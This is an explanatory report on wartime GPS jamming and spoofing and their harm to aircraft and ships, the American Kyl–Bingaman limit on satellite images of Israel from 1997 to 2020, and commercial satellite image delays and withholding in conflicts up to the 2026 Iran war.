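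The most recent figures are for the Gulf. Interference surged there during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, affecting about 1,600 vessels over one weekend, and The Maritime Executive (2025) reported that it remained intense after the ceasefire. The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 brought a larger surge. Most of the counts come from Windward, a maritime data company. The latest appears in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

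| Area and period | Ships affected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Black Sea, winter 2024–25 | 902 to 2,297 in total | Raymaker and colleagues |
| Israel and the Red Sea, winter 2024–25 | 58 to 1,002 in total | Raymaker and colleagues |
| Gulf, 15–18 June 2025 | 972 a day on average | Windward |
| Gulf, first 24 hours of the 2026 war | Nearly 1,100 | Windward |
| Gulf, 7 March 2026 | More than 1,650 | Windward |
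| Near the Strait of Hormuz, November 2026 | Up to 1,000 a day | Harding |

The ranges in the first two rows are wide because the lower figure counts only ships with sustained, obvious errors, while the higher one includes any ship with at least one impossible position. The Gulf counts use a different method, so they are not directly comparable with those in the first two rows.

Few of the ships affected in November can have been passing through the strait. In late September, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 099 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026), a naval bulletin for merchant ships, used American naval data to report about 30 transits a day, while independent trackers counted fewer than ten. The gap shows how unreliable ship broadcasts are in a war zone, where some crews switch them off and others fake them. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic*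 (2026) describes an Iranian tanker with no previous record that seemed to sail past an American blockade on 23 November.

### Harm to aircraft

Spoofing can set off false alarms in the cockpit. An airliner's ground-proximity warning system compares the aircraft's GPS position with a stored map of the terrain, so a false position over mountains can trigger an urgent "pull up" warning even at cruising height. Crews who hear it repeatedly may learn to ignore it or switch the system off, which is dangerous if they forget to switch it back on. Spoofing can also make the aircraft's clocks jump, and a few aircraft have kept navigating badly long after leaving the area.

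Jamming has also forced flights to turn back. In April 2024 two Finnair flights to Tartu, in Estonia, returned to Helsinki because the airport's approach procedure relied on GPS. Finnair suspended the route for a month until the airport introduced a procedure that did not need GPS.

The deadliest crash linked to jamming near a war zone was that of Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, which killed 38 people in December 2024. The crew reported losing GPS near Grozny, in southern Russia, and the aircraft then crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan. Jamming may have made landing at Grozny harder, but missiles caused the damage that brought the aircraft down. Russia's president later acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to it.

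The best-documented crash during GPS jamming happened far from any war, at an American site for testing the kind of regional denial that the Pentagon had promised. An air ambulance left Roswell, New Mexico, at 11:52 p.m. on 13 May 2026 to collect a patient in Ruidoso. Stars and Stripes (2026), citing investigators' preliminary findings, reported that the pilots told a controller around midnight that they had lost GPS, and that a supervisor asked the military at White Sands to stop jamming. The military stopped. According to Newsday, the pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, and controllers let the jamming resume. Shortly afterwards the plane hit a mountain, killing both pilots and the two nurses on board.

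Investigators have established that military jamming disrupted the GPS of a medical plane, a King Air, before it struck a mountain. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that the pilots had received a warning beforehand. The warning covered a radius of 240 nautical miles (444 km). The investigators have not named jamming as the cause of the crash. RNTF, a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, concedes this in *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* (2026) but argues that jamming must have been a factor.

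According to AOPA, the American association of private pilots, the airport's automated weather broadcast was out of service, so the crew could not have made an instrument approach even with GPS working. They would have needed to see the runway, but a working GPS map could still have shown them the mountain in the dark.

The jamming at White Sands was probably a safety measure. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, who has taken part in tests there, explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* that the Army surrounds its spoofing trials with strong jammers so that the false signals do not mislead civilian aircraft. The Army evidently considers losing GPS less dangerous for pilots than getting a wrong position from it.

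### Harm to ships

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Its broadcast track had jumped onto a false straight line. gCaptain reported that other ships had complained of interference the day before. In January, Raymaker and colleagues found ships whose false tracks followed the same latitude to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre, which is strong evidence that the same source was still operating.

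The evidence that spoofing caused the grounding is weaker. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's owner has not confirmed it. A crew can also check its position by radar or by eye. Raymaker and colleagues call the spoofing "responsible" for the accident, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

The tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near Hormuz in June 2025. *Front Eagle* had been broadcasting false positions, but the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed the accident to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Spoofing may have contributed to the misjudgement, but nobody has shown that it did.

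A ship that receives a false position also broadcasts it, so nearby ships see phantom vessels on their screens. "It's just chaos on your electronic chart display," Humphreys said in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). This interference probably played a smaller role in the near-halt in traffic than the laboratory suggests. Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) identifies missile and drone strikes as the main reason, and they were still killing sailors in September. Even without a collision, false positions can trigger false alarms about sanctions breaches. Windward found ships that seemed to be at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant.

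### What the armies gained

Jamming has defeated some guided weapons, most clearly Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Ukrainian assessments that reached American reporters in 2024 showed its hit rate falling below 10 per cent within months as Russian jamming improved, and Ukraine stopped firing it. Ukraine wanted better weapons and so had a reason to understate the hit rate, but its decision to give up a scarce and expensive shell is good evidence that the shell no longer worked. Ukraine has also used spoofing to send Russian attack drones off course, some of them into Belarus.

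Jamming only made other weapons less accurate. The US Air Force's published figures for its JDAM guided bomb give a typical miss of 5 metres with GPS and up to 30 metres without it, because gyroscopes and accelerometers can guide a short flight fairly well. The larger miss can protect a bunker, but the bomb still explodes in the same neighbourhood.

To get around the jamming, both armies in Ukraine fitted drones and bombs with antennas that ignore signals from the direction of the jammer, added cameras that match the ground below to a stored picture, and from 2024 controlled many short-range drones through fibre-optic cable. Jamming remains useful against older and cheaper weapons and forces the enemy to spend money, but its effect on any one weapon seems to last months rather than years.

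Civilians adapt much more slowly. Humphreys blames the certification process for aviation equipment, which keeps airliners dependent on a single GPS frequency long after better receivers are on sale. The shipping companies Harding describes have gone back to training crews in traditional navigation.

### The law

The laws of war require an attacker to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and choosing a suitable weapon. Law professor Blank (2025) argues in *The Law of Armed Conflict* that an army that loses satellite navigation still has this duty in full, but that fewer precautions are feasible. No general rule obliges an army to use precision weapons, so a commander without GPS may lawfully use unguided ones if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. According to Germany's military manual, however, in some situations only a precision weapon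 can meet the law's requirements. If jamming rules out that weapon, the army must postpone or cancel the attack.

Blank worries that armies used to precise weapons will either dismiss the rules as impossible to follow or settle for a very low standard, and recommends training commanders to apply the law without their usual tools. The essay concentrates on the attacker and leaves open what a defender owes to people living where a diverted drone comes down, though defenders must also take feasible precautions for civilians under their control.

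Peacetime rules on interference are clear, but nobody can enforce them against a government. In 2013 the United States fined a man $32,000 after a GPS jammer in New Jersey disrupted Newark Airport. In 2025 the UN agencies for telecommunications, civil aviation and shipping jointly urged states to "take necessary measures to prevent satellite systems from suffering harmful interference". Kriezis and colleagues point out that none of the three can force a country to stop, least of all one that believes its security is at stake.

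The British government is pressing the UN shipping agency to approve eLoran, a network of powerful ground transmitters, as a substitute for satellites in providing positions to ships' electronic charts, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). eLoran's signal is far stronger than a satellite's, so it is harder to jam.

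## The American limit on satellite images of Israel, 1997 to 2020

For about twenty years, American companies photographed Israel in fine detail from satellites but sold blurred copies because of a law called the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment. Satellite photographs are easier to degrade for a single place than satellite navigation is, because companies process each image before selling it, whereas an army has to put transmitters nearby to disrupt navigation.

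Under this law, an American agency may license a private company to collect or distribute satellite images of Israel only if the images are "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources. Regulators took this to mean foreign commercial sources. A matching clause restricts the government's release of its own images. Congress passed the amendment in September 1996 as part of the defence act for 1997, so it is usually dated to 1997. The law does not specify a resolution, so officials had to find out how detailed the images sold by foreign companies were and set the limit at that level. No other country, including the United States, has such protection.

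### How old spy photographs led to the law

In 1994 an American company, Eyeglass, planned a ground station in Saudi Arabia that could have received detailed images of Israel. More than 60 senators protested, and in May 1995 the company agreed to alter its satellite so that it could not photograph the country. *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, a 2018 study by the Oxford archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley, traces the amendment to a different event. In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 860,000 photographs that American spy satellites had taken between 1960 and 1972. On 25 June 1996 Israel's most-read newspaper printed one of them, showing the nuclear reactor at Dimona, on its front page.

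Senators Jon Kyl and Jeff Bingaman proposed their amendment the next day. According to the Congressional Record (1996), Kyl warned that the photographs showed air bases and scientific sites in 2-metre detail and could help enemies plan long-range attacks or terrorist assaults. Bingaman argued that Israel, a small country, had long relied on control of its airspace to keep enemies from finding its defence facilities. Several American companies now planned to sell images with 1-metre detail. He wanted to preserve Israel's advantage "as long as possible" and thought that excluding Israel for "the next decade or so" would not hurt American firms.

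The Senate's version also let the president protect other countries, and it compared American images with those "routinely" available elsewhere. The final law has neither provision. Aviation Week's *Conferees water down provision on sale of spy-quality imagery* reported that House and Senate negotiators had weakened the Senate's text.

The law came too late to stop the release that prompted it, because the government had begun selling the photographs in March 1996. But it held back sharper pictures from later spy satellites, which showed details of 0.6 to 1.2 metres. At least a hundred of these pictures were still secret when Zerbini and Fradley wrote.

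Although the wording covers only Israel, regulators and companies also applied the limit to the West Bank, Gaza and the Golan Heights. Zerbini and Fradley attribute its extension to the Palestinian territories to Washington's refusal to recognise a Palestinian state. Companies sometimes went further, and *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley, 2020) reports that the limit at times affected border areas of Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon. Joe Morrison of the satellite company Umbra explained why in Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* (October 2023), saying there was "absolutely no upside to testing the limits of this thing." If one corner of an image includes Israel, Umbra applies the limit to the whole image.

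### What a 2-metre pixel hides

Specialists describe the detail in a satellite image by its *ground sampling distance*, the width on the ground of one pixel. The limit was 2 metres from 1998 until 2020, when it became 0.4 metres. The sides of a 0.4-metre pixel are one-fifth as long as those of a 2-metre pixel, so it takes 25 times as many pixels to cover the same ground. The table applies this to objects of typical size, seen from directly above.

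| Object | Pixels at 2 m | Pixels at 0.4 m | What a viewer can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 10 × 10 m | 25 | 625 | A pale block at 2 m; the shape of the roof and any extension at 0.4 m |
| Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | 2 | 51 | A smudge at 2 m; plainly a car at 0.4 m |
| Looter's pit, 2 m across | Less than 1 | 20 | Nothing at 2 m; a round hole at 0.4 m |
| Person, 0.5 × 0.5 m | A sixteenth | 1 or 2 | Nothing at 2 m; a dot at 0.4 m |

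The BBC's *Israel-Gaza*, a report from May 2021, states that objects the size of a person are easy to pick out at the new resolution. This slightly overstates the case, since a person fills only a pixel or two and often shows up mainly by their shadow. Larger features, such as runways, new roads, housing estates and the spread of farmland, were already visible in the 2-metre images.

Blurring usually happened after the satellite had taken the picture. Zerbini and Fradley compare the ancient mound at Jericho, in the West Bank, with a similar site 35 kilometres away in Jordan, which is sharp on Google Earth. An American satellite photographed Jericho in April 2011, probably at a resolution of 0.5 metres, and the company reduced the resolution to about 2 metres before selling the image.

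### The test of foreign availability

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses private imaging satellites. In November 1996 it decided that a resolution of 1 metre was acceptable, because officials judged Russia's 2-metre film photographs equivalent to 1-metre digital images. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments overruled that decision. They found no reliable foreign supply of 1-metre images, and the limit became 2 metres.

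Under rules issued in 2006, foreign images counted only if they were "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities". This in effect restored the word "routinely", which Congress had dropped. The regulators also promised to review the market every year and publish the results, but Zerbini and Fradley found only a brief mention of one review, in 2007.

The two archaeologists needed better images for EAMENA, an Oxford project that uses satellite pictures to record endangered archaeological sites in the Middle East and North Africa. In early 2017 they spent two weeks checking what foreign companies sold, and found that several had begun selling sharper images than the American limit allowed years earlier.

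| Satellites | Operator's country | Detail as sold | In orbit since | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pléiades | France | 0.5 m | 2011–12 | All of Israel and the Palestinian territories |
| Kompsat-3 | South Korea | 0.5 m | 2012 | All of both |
| Deimos-2 | Spain | 0.75 m | 2014 | 44% of the West Bank, 26% of Israel |
| TripleSat | Britain and China | 0.8 m | 2015 | Nearly all of both |
| Kompsat-3A | South Korea | 0.4 m | 2015 | 6% of Israel, 16% of the Palestinian territories |

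The resolution figures in the table somewhat overstate the detail in the images. Kompsat-3A takes pictures at 0.55 metres, and software then divides them into smaller pixels, which adds little information. Even so, every satellite in the table had a resolution much finer than 2 metres.

Zerbini and Fradley also tried to buy images from American dealers. One refused to sell them Pléiades images, then agreed after checking. Another insisted that it could not sell Pléiades images of the area at a resolution finer than 2 metres, but offered the Korean ones, which were sharper.

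The regulators reviewed the market and kept the limit. NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) acknowledged that foreign satellites were taking sharper pictures, but did not count them as commercially available because very little was for sale, customers had to apply, and the licences often barred buyers from passing the images on.

NOAA did not publish its method, so descriptions of it come from its critics. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, a memo from a Palestinian policy network, calls the method circular, because NOAA staff apparently tried to buy images as Americans and were blocked by the restriction they were reviewing. This should not have happened, because dealers in foreign images needed no American licence and the limit did not legally bind them. But the refusals Zerbini and Fradley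 received show that some dealers believed it did.

The next review relaxed the limit. Brothers (2020), in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, the regulator's briefing on the results on 25 June 2020, counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries with satellites sharper than 2 metres. The regulator contacted 16 operators and dealers. Five sold such images of Israel, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. Two independent analyses of each of 12 sample images confirmed the resolution that the sellers advertised. The sharpest sample had a resolution of 0.4 metres, and the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) made that the new limit for old and new images on 21 July.

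SpaceNews reported that Brothers told an advisory committee that foreign images had become easier to buy through dealers since 2018. EAMENA's *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza* disputes this, because the French and Korean satellites had been working for years. Markets can take time to open after a launch, but United Nations analysts used Pléiades images to assess damage in Gaza in 2014, so foreign images were obtainable before 2018. Only five of 16 sellers offered them even in 2020, so the result depended heavily on how strictly officials read "readily and consistently".

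Zerbini and Fradley suggest that American companies had little to gain from pressing for an earlier change and risked annoying the government that licensed them, while NOAA lacked the staff to watch a fast-growing market. The archaeologists and Al-Shabaka kept raising the issue at the regulator's meetings until it agreed to reconsider the limit.

### What the limit did for Israel's security

The limit probably kept detailed images off the market at first. Brothers described it as an effective control while most imaging satellites were under American jurisdiction, until roughly 2012. That does not show that it hampered anyone planning an attack, and there is no public evidence that it prevented one.

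Israel's fear was reasonable, since militants did use commercial images. In Gaza City in 2011, a rocket maker for the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades showed a journalist how he used Google Earth to choose targets in Israel (Weinberger, 2011). But his images were the blurred ones, with pixels of about 2 metres, so the limit had not stopped him. Unguided rockets miss by far more than that, so sharper images would have helped him little. They would be more useful for picking out one building inside a base or finding a missile launcher that had moved.

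The 2-metre limit also fitted poorly with the original argument. Kyl had objected to old photographs because they showed Israeli bases in 2-metre detail, but the limit allowed American companies to sell new photographs of the same bases in the same detail.

Israeli officials differed over how much satellite images threatened the country. In 2000, after an American group had published spy photographs of an Israeli missile base, a senior defence official said in Bergman's *No more secrets* (2000), "We're not afraid of the photographs." The official said Israel had prepared for such satellites, and expected publication mainly to affect world opinion about its undeclared nuclear weapons. But Amnon Harari, who ran the defence ministry's space programmes, said in Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020), "It's always preferable to be seen blurred,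 rather than precisely." The newspaper reported fears that both groups would use commercial images to plan rocket strikes.

By then these enemies had other sources of images. Analysts in NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* (2023) pointed out that Hamas could turn to Iran's satellites and that Chinese companies also sold images. Blurring photographs also does not stop people from finding Israeli air-defence batteries in radar images. The Federation of American Scientists' *An X reveals a Diamond* describes how researchers located the batteries in free European radar images, where the batteries' own radars cause visible interference.

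Israel's mapping agency also published good images of the country on its own website, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford archaeologists win access to restricted satellite images of Israel*. The American limit was still of some use to Israel, which could choose the dates of its own pictures and leave out sensitive sites but could not do the same with a foreign company's archive. Al-Shabaka therefore goes too far when it concludes that the limit was "utterly pointless". After 2012 the limit mostly denied free, convenient images to people with little money and no government to help them. Small armed groups may have been among them, but Hamas and Hezbollah, the two armed groups that worried Israel most, had Iran's support.

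### What it cost archaeologists and human rights researchers

Most archaeological sites in the Palestinian territories were invisible in the images that EAMENA could use. Zerbini and Fradley compare two images of one site. The blurred American image, from August 2013, shows only featureless ground, while the French image, from that November, shows round pits, probably dug by looters. The project was training Palestinian archaeologists to monitor sites with satellite images, but without detail they could neither find new sites nor see damage to known ones.

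Buying foreign images solved only part of the problem, because the French archive goes back only to 2012. American companies held the sharp originals from the preceding decade and could not sell them. Anyone studying how a village, a settlement or an ancient site had changed since 2000 therefore had to compare a blurred image with a clear one.

Researchers tracking Israeli settlement had trouble telling what had been built. Hagit Ofran of Peace Now, an Israeli group that opposes the settlements, complained that a new house looked much like a chicken coop. Al-Shabaka's *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception* argues that the limit also made it harder to document demolished homes and to measure the damage from the wars in Gaza between 2008 and 2014. Al-Shabaka campaigns for Palestinian rights, but the table above supports its basic point. At a resolution of 2 metres, researchers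 could see that a large building was gone, but could hardly make out a damaged roof.

According to Mother Jones' *Why Google Earth Can't Show You Israel* (2011), the law prevented Human Rights Watch from including detailed images of Gaza in its reports. The UN damage study of 2014 shows that organisations able to obtain French images could get round the limit. Volunteers and small groups who relied on free maps did not have that option.

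### Free maps after the change

The new limit allowed companies to sell sharper images but did not require anyone to publish them. Ten months later, when Israel and Hamas fought in May 2021, the newest picture of Gaza on Google Earth dated from 2016, and cars were barely visible in it. Google Earth showed individual people in Pyongyang, North Korea. Apple's and Microsoft's maps of Gaza were still coarse, according to Vice.

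The law no longer prevented the sale of sharp images of Gaza, and the American company Maxar was selling them at 0.4 metres. A picture it took on 12 May 2021 showed a tower block that had just been destroyed. But investigators trying to work out which buildings had been hit often had no access to such pictures and mostly relied on free maps. Apple told the BBC that it was working on an update. Google said it considered sharper images as they became available but had "no plans to share".

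Google later sharpened its images of much of Israel but not Gaza. Middle East Eye's *Google is blurring satellite imagery of Israel* reported that in 2022 Google blurred its images of parts of Israel again, including the main airport, without giving a reason. Google had still not sharpened its images of Gaza, about two years after the American limit changed.

Sharp free images of Gaza eventually appeared, including a French one taken in May 2022. Around the end of 2023, EAMENA checked again and found that Google Earth had added only four detailed scenes of Gaza City since 2020, none taken during the 2021 fighting. A Maxar image from September 2020, two months after the change, is still blurred on Google Earth. By comparison, Google Earth had 93 detailed scenes of the old city of Sana'a, in Yemen, going back to 2004. EAMENA thinks the old limit partly explains the gap, because there had been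 little reason to update blurred images.

The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment remained in force after 2020. In August 2023 NOAA lifted its other limits on detail but kept the one for Israel. By then French satellites launched in 2021 were photographing the area at 0.3 metres. EAMENA argues that this should have led NOAA to allow even finer detail, but reports that the agency was unwilling to reconsider the limit. During the later wars in Gaza and Iran, delays and refusals by the satellite companies restricted access to images more than the limit on detail did.

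## Delayed and withheld satellite images, from Afghanistan to Iran

The law on images of Israel limited how much detail American companies could sell. In the wars since 2001, governments and companies have mostly controlled how soon an image reaches buyers and who may buy it. American licensing rules give the government the power to impose such controls, but no administration has formally used it.

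### Shutter control and the ways around it

*Shutter control* is a government's power to stop licensed satellite companies from taking or selling images of an area. According to *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), every American company that photographs the Earth from orbit has needed a government licence since 1992, which lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security reasons. AFP's *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* also lists foreign policy as a permitted reason. *Blind Spots* argues that such an order is largely safe from a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects the press, because the government issues it to a satellite company and not to a publisher.

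In 2020 the government made the power harder to use. It accepted that foreign satellites could produce much of the same data, and it promised to apply any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

Officials can more easily buy up the images or ask companies to hold them back, and neither method comes with rules on which area is covered or for how long. An informal request also leaves no order to contest. Companies have sometimes held back images without any public request.

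### Buying the whole supply, 2001

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in fine detail was Ikonos, owned by the American company Space Imaging. Its sharpest pictures had 1-metre pixels. CJR recounts that the Pentagon bought all of the satellite's available time over Afghanistan. Press reports put the price at about $1.9 million for the first month, and critics called the deal "chequebook shutter control".

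The purchase probably did little to protect American forces. Few were on the ground in the first weeks, and the Taliban had hardly any weapons that satellite images would have helped to aim. The Pentagon got useful images from the deal, while journalists lost their best independent view of what the bombing had hit. The method also depended on a single seller, and within a few years there were several.

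### Gaza and Ukraine, 2023 to 2025

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel began bombing Gaza, the American companies Planet Labs and Maxar Technologies (since renamed Vantor) restricted images of the territory. Semafor's *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* reported that Planet's subscribers could not get its 50-centimetre images of Gaza after 22 October. Pictures from the company's smaller satellites showed the surrounding area in detail, but solid blocks of colour covered the strip. Some newspapers still received images after a short delay. On 3 November, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* began publishing Planet pictures taken two days earlier.

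These limits did not come from a formal government order. It is unknown whether officials asked for them privately, though Nathaniel Raymond, who runs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that such limits are "business as usual" and that the public has only recently learned of them.

In May 2024 Ukraine announced that it had signed a memorandum with satellite companies, which it did not name, to limit the distribution of images of its own territory because Russia could exploit them.

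In March 2025, after President Trump paused American aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended Ukraine's access to the service through which it shares unclassified commercial satellite images with allies. The agency buys these images for the US government. The aim was to press Kyiv into negotiations, not to keep images from an enemy. Access returned within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. CJR reports that companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own imaging systems.

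### Planet's restrictions in the Iran war

After the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. Planet, which operates more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, more often than any other commercial firm. For about a week, its subscribers could follow the damage on both sides. On 2 March CNN published an image of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the drone attack. A day later *The New York Times* surveyed the damage to American sites across the Gulf.

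Planet then tightened access in three steps.

| Announced in 2026 | What Planet did | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images by 96 hours | Gulf states and adjacent conflict zones, but not Iran |
| 9 to 11 March | Delayed new images by 14 days | All of Iran and nearby allied bases as well |
| 4 April | Withheld images taken since 9 March indefinitely, apart from those it chose to release | Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region |

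An AFP report on Space War quotes Planet's terms for the 96-hour delay, including the exception for Iran. Sources differ on the date of the 14-day delay. Breaking Defense obtained a notice to customers dated 9 March (*Nowhere to hide*, 2026). *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported the change on 10 March, and CJR gives 11 March. The notice is the best evidence, and 9 March is also the date from which Planet later withheld all images.

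By backdating the April hold, Planet closed off almost two weeks of images that its customers, and anyone buying through them, could already have had. Under a 14-day delay, pictures taken up to 21 March would have been available by 4 April.

Planet did not exempt any class of commercial customer. It moved to a "managed access model", under which it would release individual images for "urgent, mission-critical requirements or in the public interest", according to an email quoted by The Wire (2026). Customers could still get images of the rest of the world. The company declined to say how far the restricted area extended, but the BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* reports that, based on a check of Planet's portal, the area seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza.

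### Who decided

In March Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, but that nobody had told it to act. A spokesperson quoted in Briefly's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* said the delay was "Planet's decision". In April Planet told customers that the US government had asked "all satellite imagery providers" to withhold images of the area voluntarily and indefinitely. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) gives the stated grounds as "safety and operational security reasons". The Pentagon declined to comment on whether it had made the request.

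Vantor contradicted part of this, telling Reuters that the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The company already had its own controls for parts of the Middle East, which could limit who ordered new pictures or bought old ones of areas where American and allied forces were operating or adversaries were attacking. Perhaps officials saw no need to ask a company that was already doing roughly what they wanted. Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*, which relays reporting by *The Economist*, notes that Vantor had long withheld pictures of American bases, whereas Planet had been more open.

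Vantor said it would not delay the images of the region that it gave to journalists, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. It released some pictures early in the war, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, but CJR found that its releases from the Gulf soon stopped. A Vantor executive had written in one of the company's March posts that when images are widely available "it becomes much harder to obscure what is actually happening".

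Smaller American suppliers said even less. BlackSky declined to comment, and Iceye, Satellogic and Capella Space did not answer CJR's questions.

Commercial interests may have influenced Planet's voluntary hold. An imaging expert told the BBC that firms with military contracts can comply with requests to withhold images for commercial reasons, and revenue figures make this believable. CJR reports that defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and had grown by more than half in the previous year. *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a *New York Times* investigation, puts the defence and intelligence share of revenue at up to 59 per cent for some operators. The same summary mentions gaps in coverage of places far from Iran, including Edwards Air Force Base in California, Djibouti,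 Crete and South Sudan. Planet may still have sincerely wanted to keep its pictures away from people firing missiles at its own country's soldiers.

### Whether access returned

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), a trade report of 5 July, described Planet restoring access and opening the withheld archive almost four months after the hold's effective date. At least some new images became available too. In *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins*, Godin (2026) used high-resolution Planet images taken in September to show that Israeli forces had demolished more buildings in Gaza, including schools in Rafah. Bellingcat, the investigative group that published the article, had access to Planet's images, while the newest free images on Google's maps came from the European company Airbus and dated from February.

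But reports of restrictions continued. In late August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described limits on images of Iran and Gaza. On 12 November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described restrictions across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that companies were still limiting access.

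Both of the latest articles rely on *The New York Times*, and some of what they describe happened in the spring, so they may make the autumn restrictions look more complete than they were. The September pictures show that Planet's total hold no longer applied to at least one customer. Access at the end of 2026 was therefore probably partial, with the companies deciding who saw what. Neither the companies nor the government had published a list of the areas affected.

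### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied the United States was responsible. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the matter was under investigation and that open sources were "not the place to determine what did or did not happen".

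News organisations worked it out anyway, from satellite images and video. CBS News compared Planet's images from before and after the strike and found destroyed buildings that appeared to be inside a neighbouring Iranian military compound, and another building with a hole in its roof. This suggested that the school had been hit during an attack on the base. The precision of the hits pointed to guided weapons, which made a stray Iranian rocket less likely. Bellingcat then identified the missile by matching footage from Minab with a clip of an American Tomahawk cruise missile flying over Tehran. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) adds that many news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion.

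Planet's restrictions came too late to affect this work. The 96-hour delay began six days after the strike and left out Iran, and the April hold did not reach back before 9 March. The case therefore shows what investigators could do with open access, and makes it possible to estimate what each limit would have cost them:

- **With a 14-day delay**, the pictures would have appeared on 14 March. The video of the missile would still have circulated, but for two weeks nobody outside government could have used Planet's images to check where the missiles fell.
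- **With an indefinite hold**, Planet would have had to decide that the pictures were in the public interest, at a time when the government that had requested the hold was denying responsibility.

Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, told GIJN that the delay mainly reduced how certain his team could be early on. Benjamin Strick, an independent investigator, told CJR that satellite images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while governments are still disputing what happened. He called Planet's images "central" to documenting the damage at the school, which outsiders could not visit, and said that without them the strike might have remained a disputed claim. He may be slightly overstating their importance, since the video was good evidence and another company's satellite might have photographed the site. But other evidence was scarcer than usual because Iran's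 government had blocked most Western media and imposed a near-total communications blackout. Gulf governments were also detaining people for sharing pictures of Iranian attacks.

Reporters told CJR that with normal access they would have examined weapons, the positions of forces and damage to American sites. Some of the lost work was unrelated to the war. Logan Williams of Bellingcat had used Planet's frequent images to track ships smuggling stolen grain, which often hide or falsify their positions.

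Ordinary people had also come to depend on commercial images. Arab News' *Unable to return, displaced southern Lebanese turn to satellite images* (2026) reported that in June, displaced families from southern Lebanon were pooling money with their neighbours to buy images that might show whether their houses were still standing. They evidently found a supplier, but Planet's hold covered Lebanon, so they had fewer to choose from.

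### What journalists used instead

The free substitute was imagery from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme. Its Sentinel-2 satellites take colour pictures with 10-metre pixels, so a whole house may fill only one. The pictures show large changes well but are nearly useless for examining a single roof.

Journalists still learned a lot from Copernicus images within those limits. *The New York Times* used them to show Israel's destruction of whole towns in southern Lebanon, Bloomberg spotted tankers apparently loading at Iran's main oil terminal on Kharg Island, and Reuters found a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres nearby. Bellingcat used data from Sentinel-1, a radar satellite, to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. All of these subjects are either large or made up of many small things. Abdel-Ghani relays the complaint that, under current restrictions,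 investigators struggle to tell what kind of building was destroyed and which weapon destroyed it.

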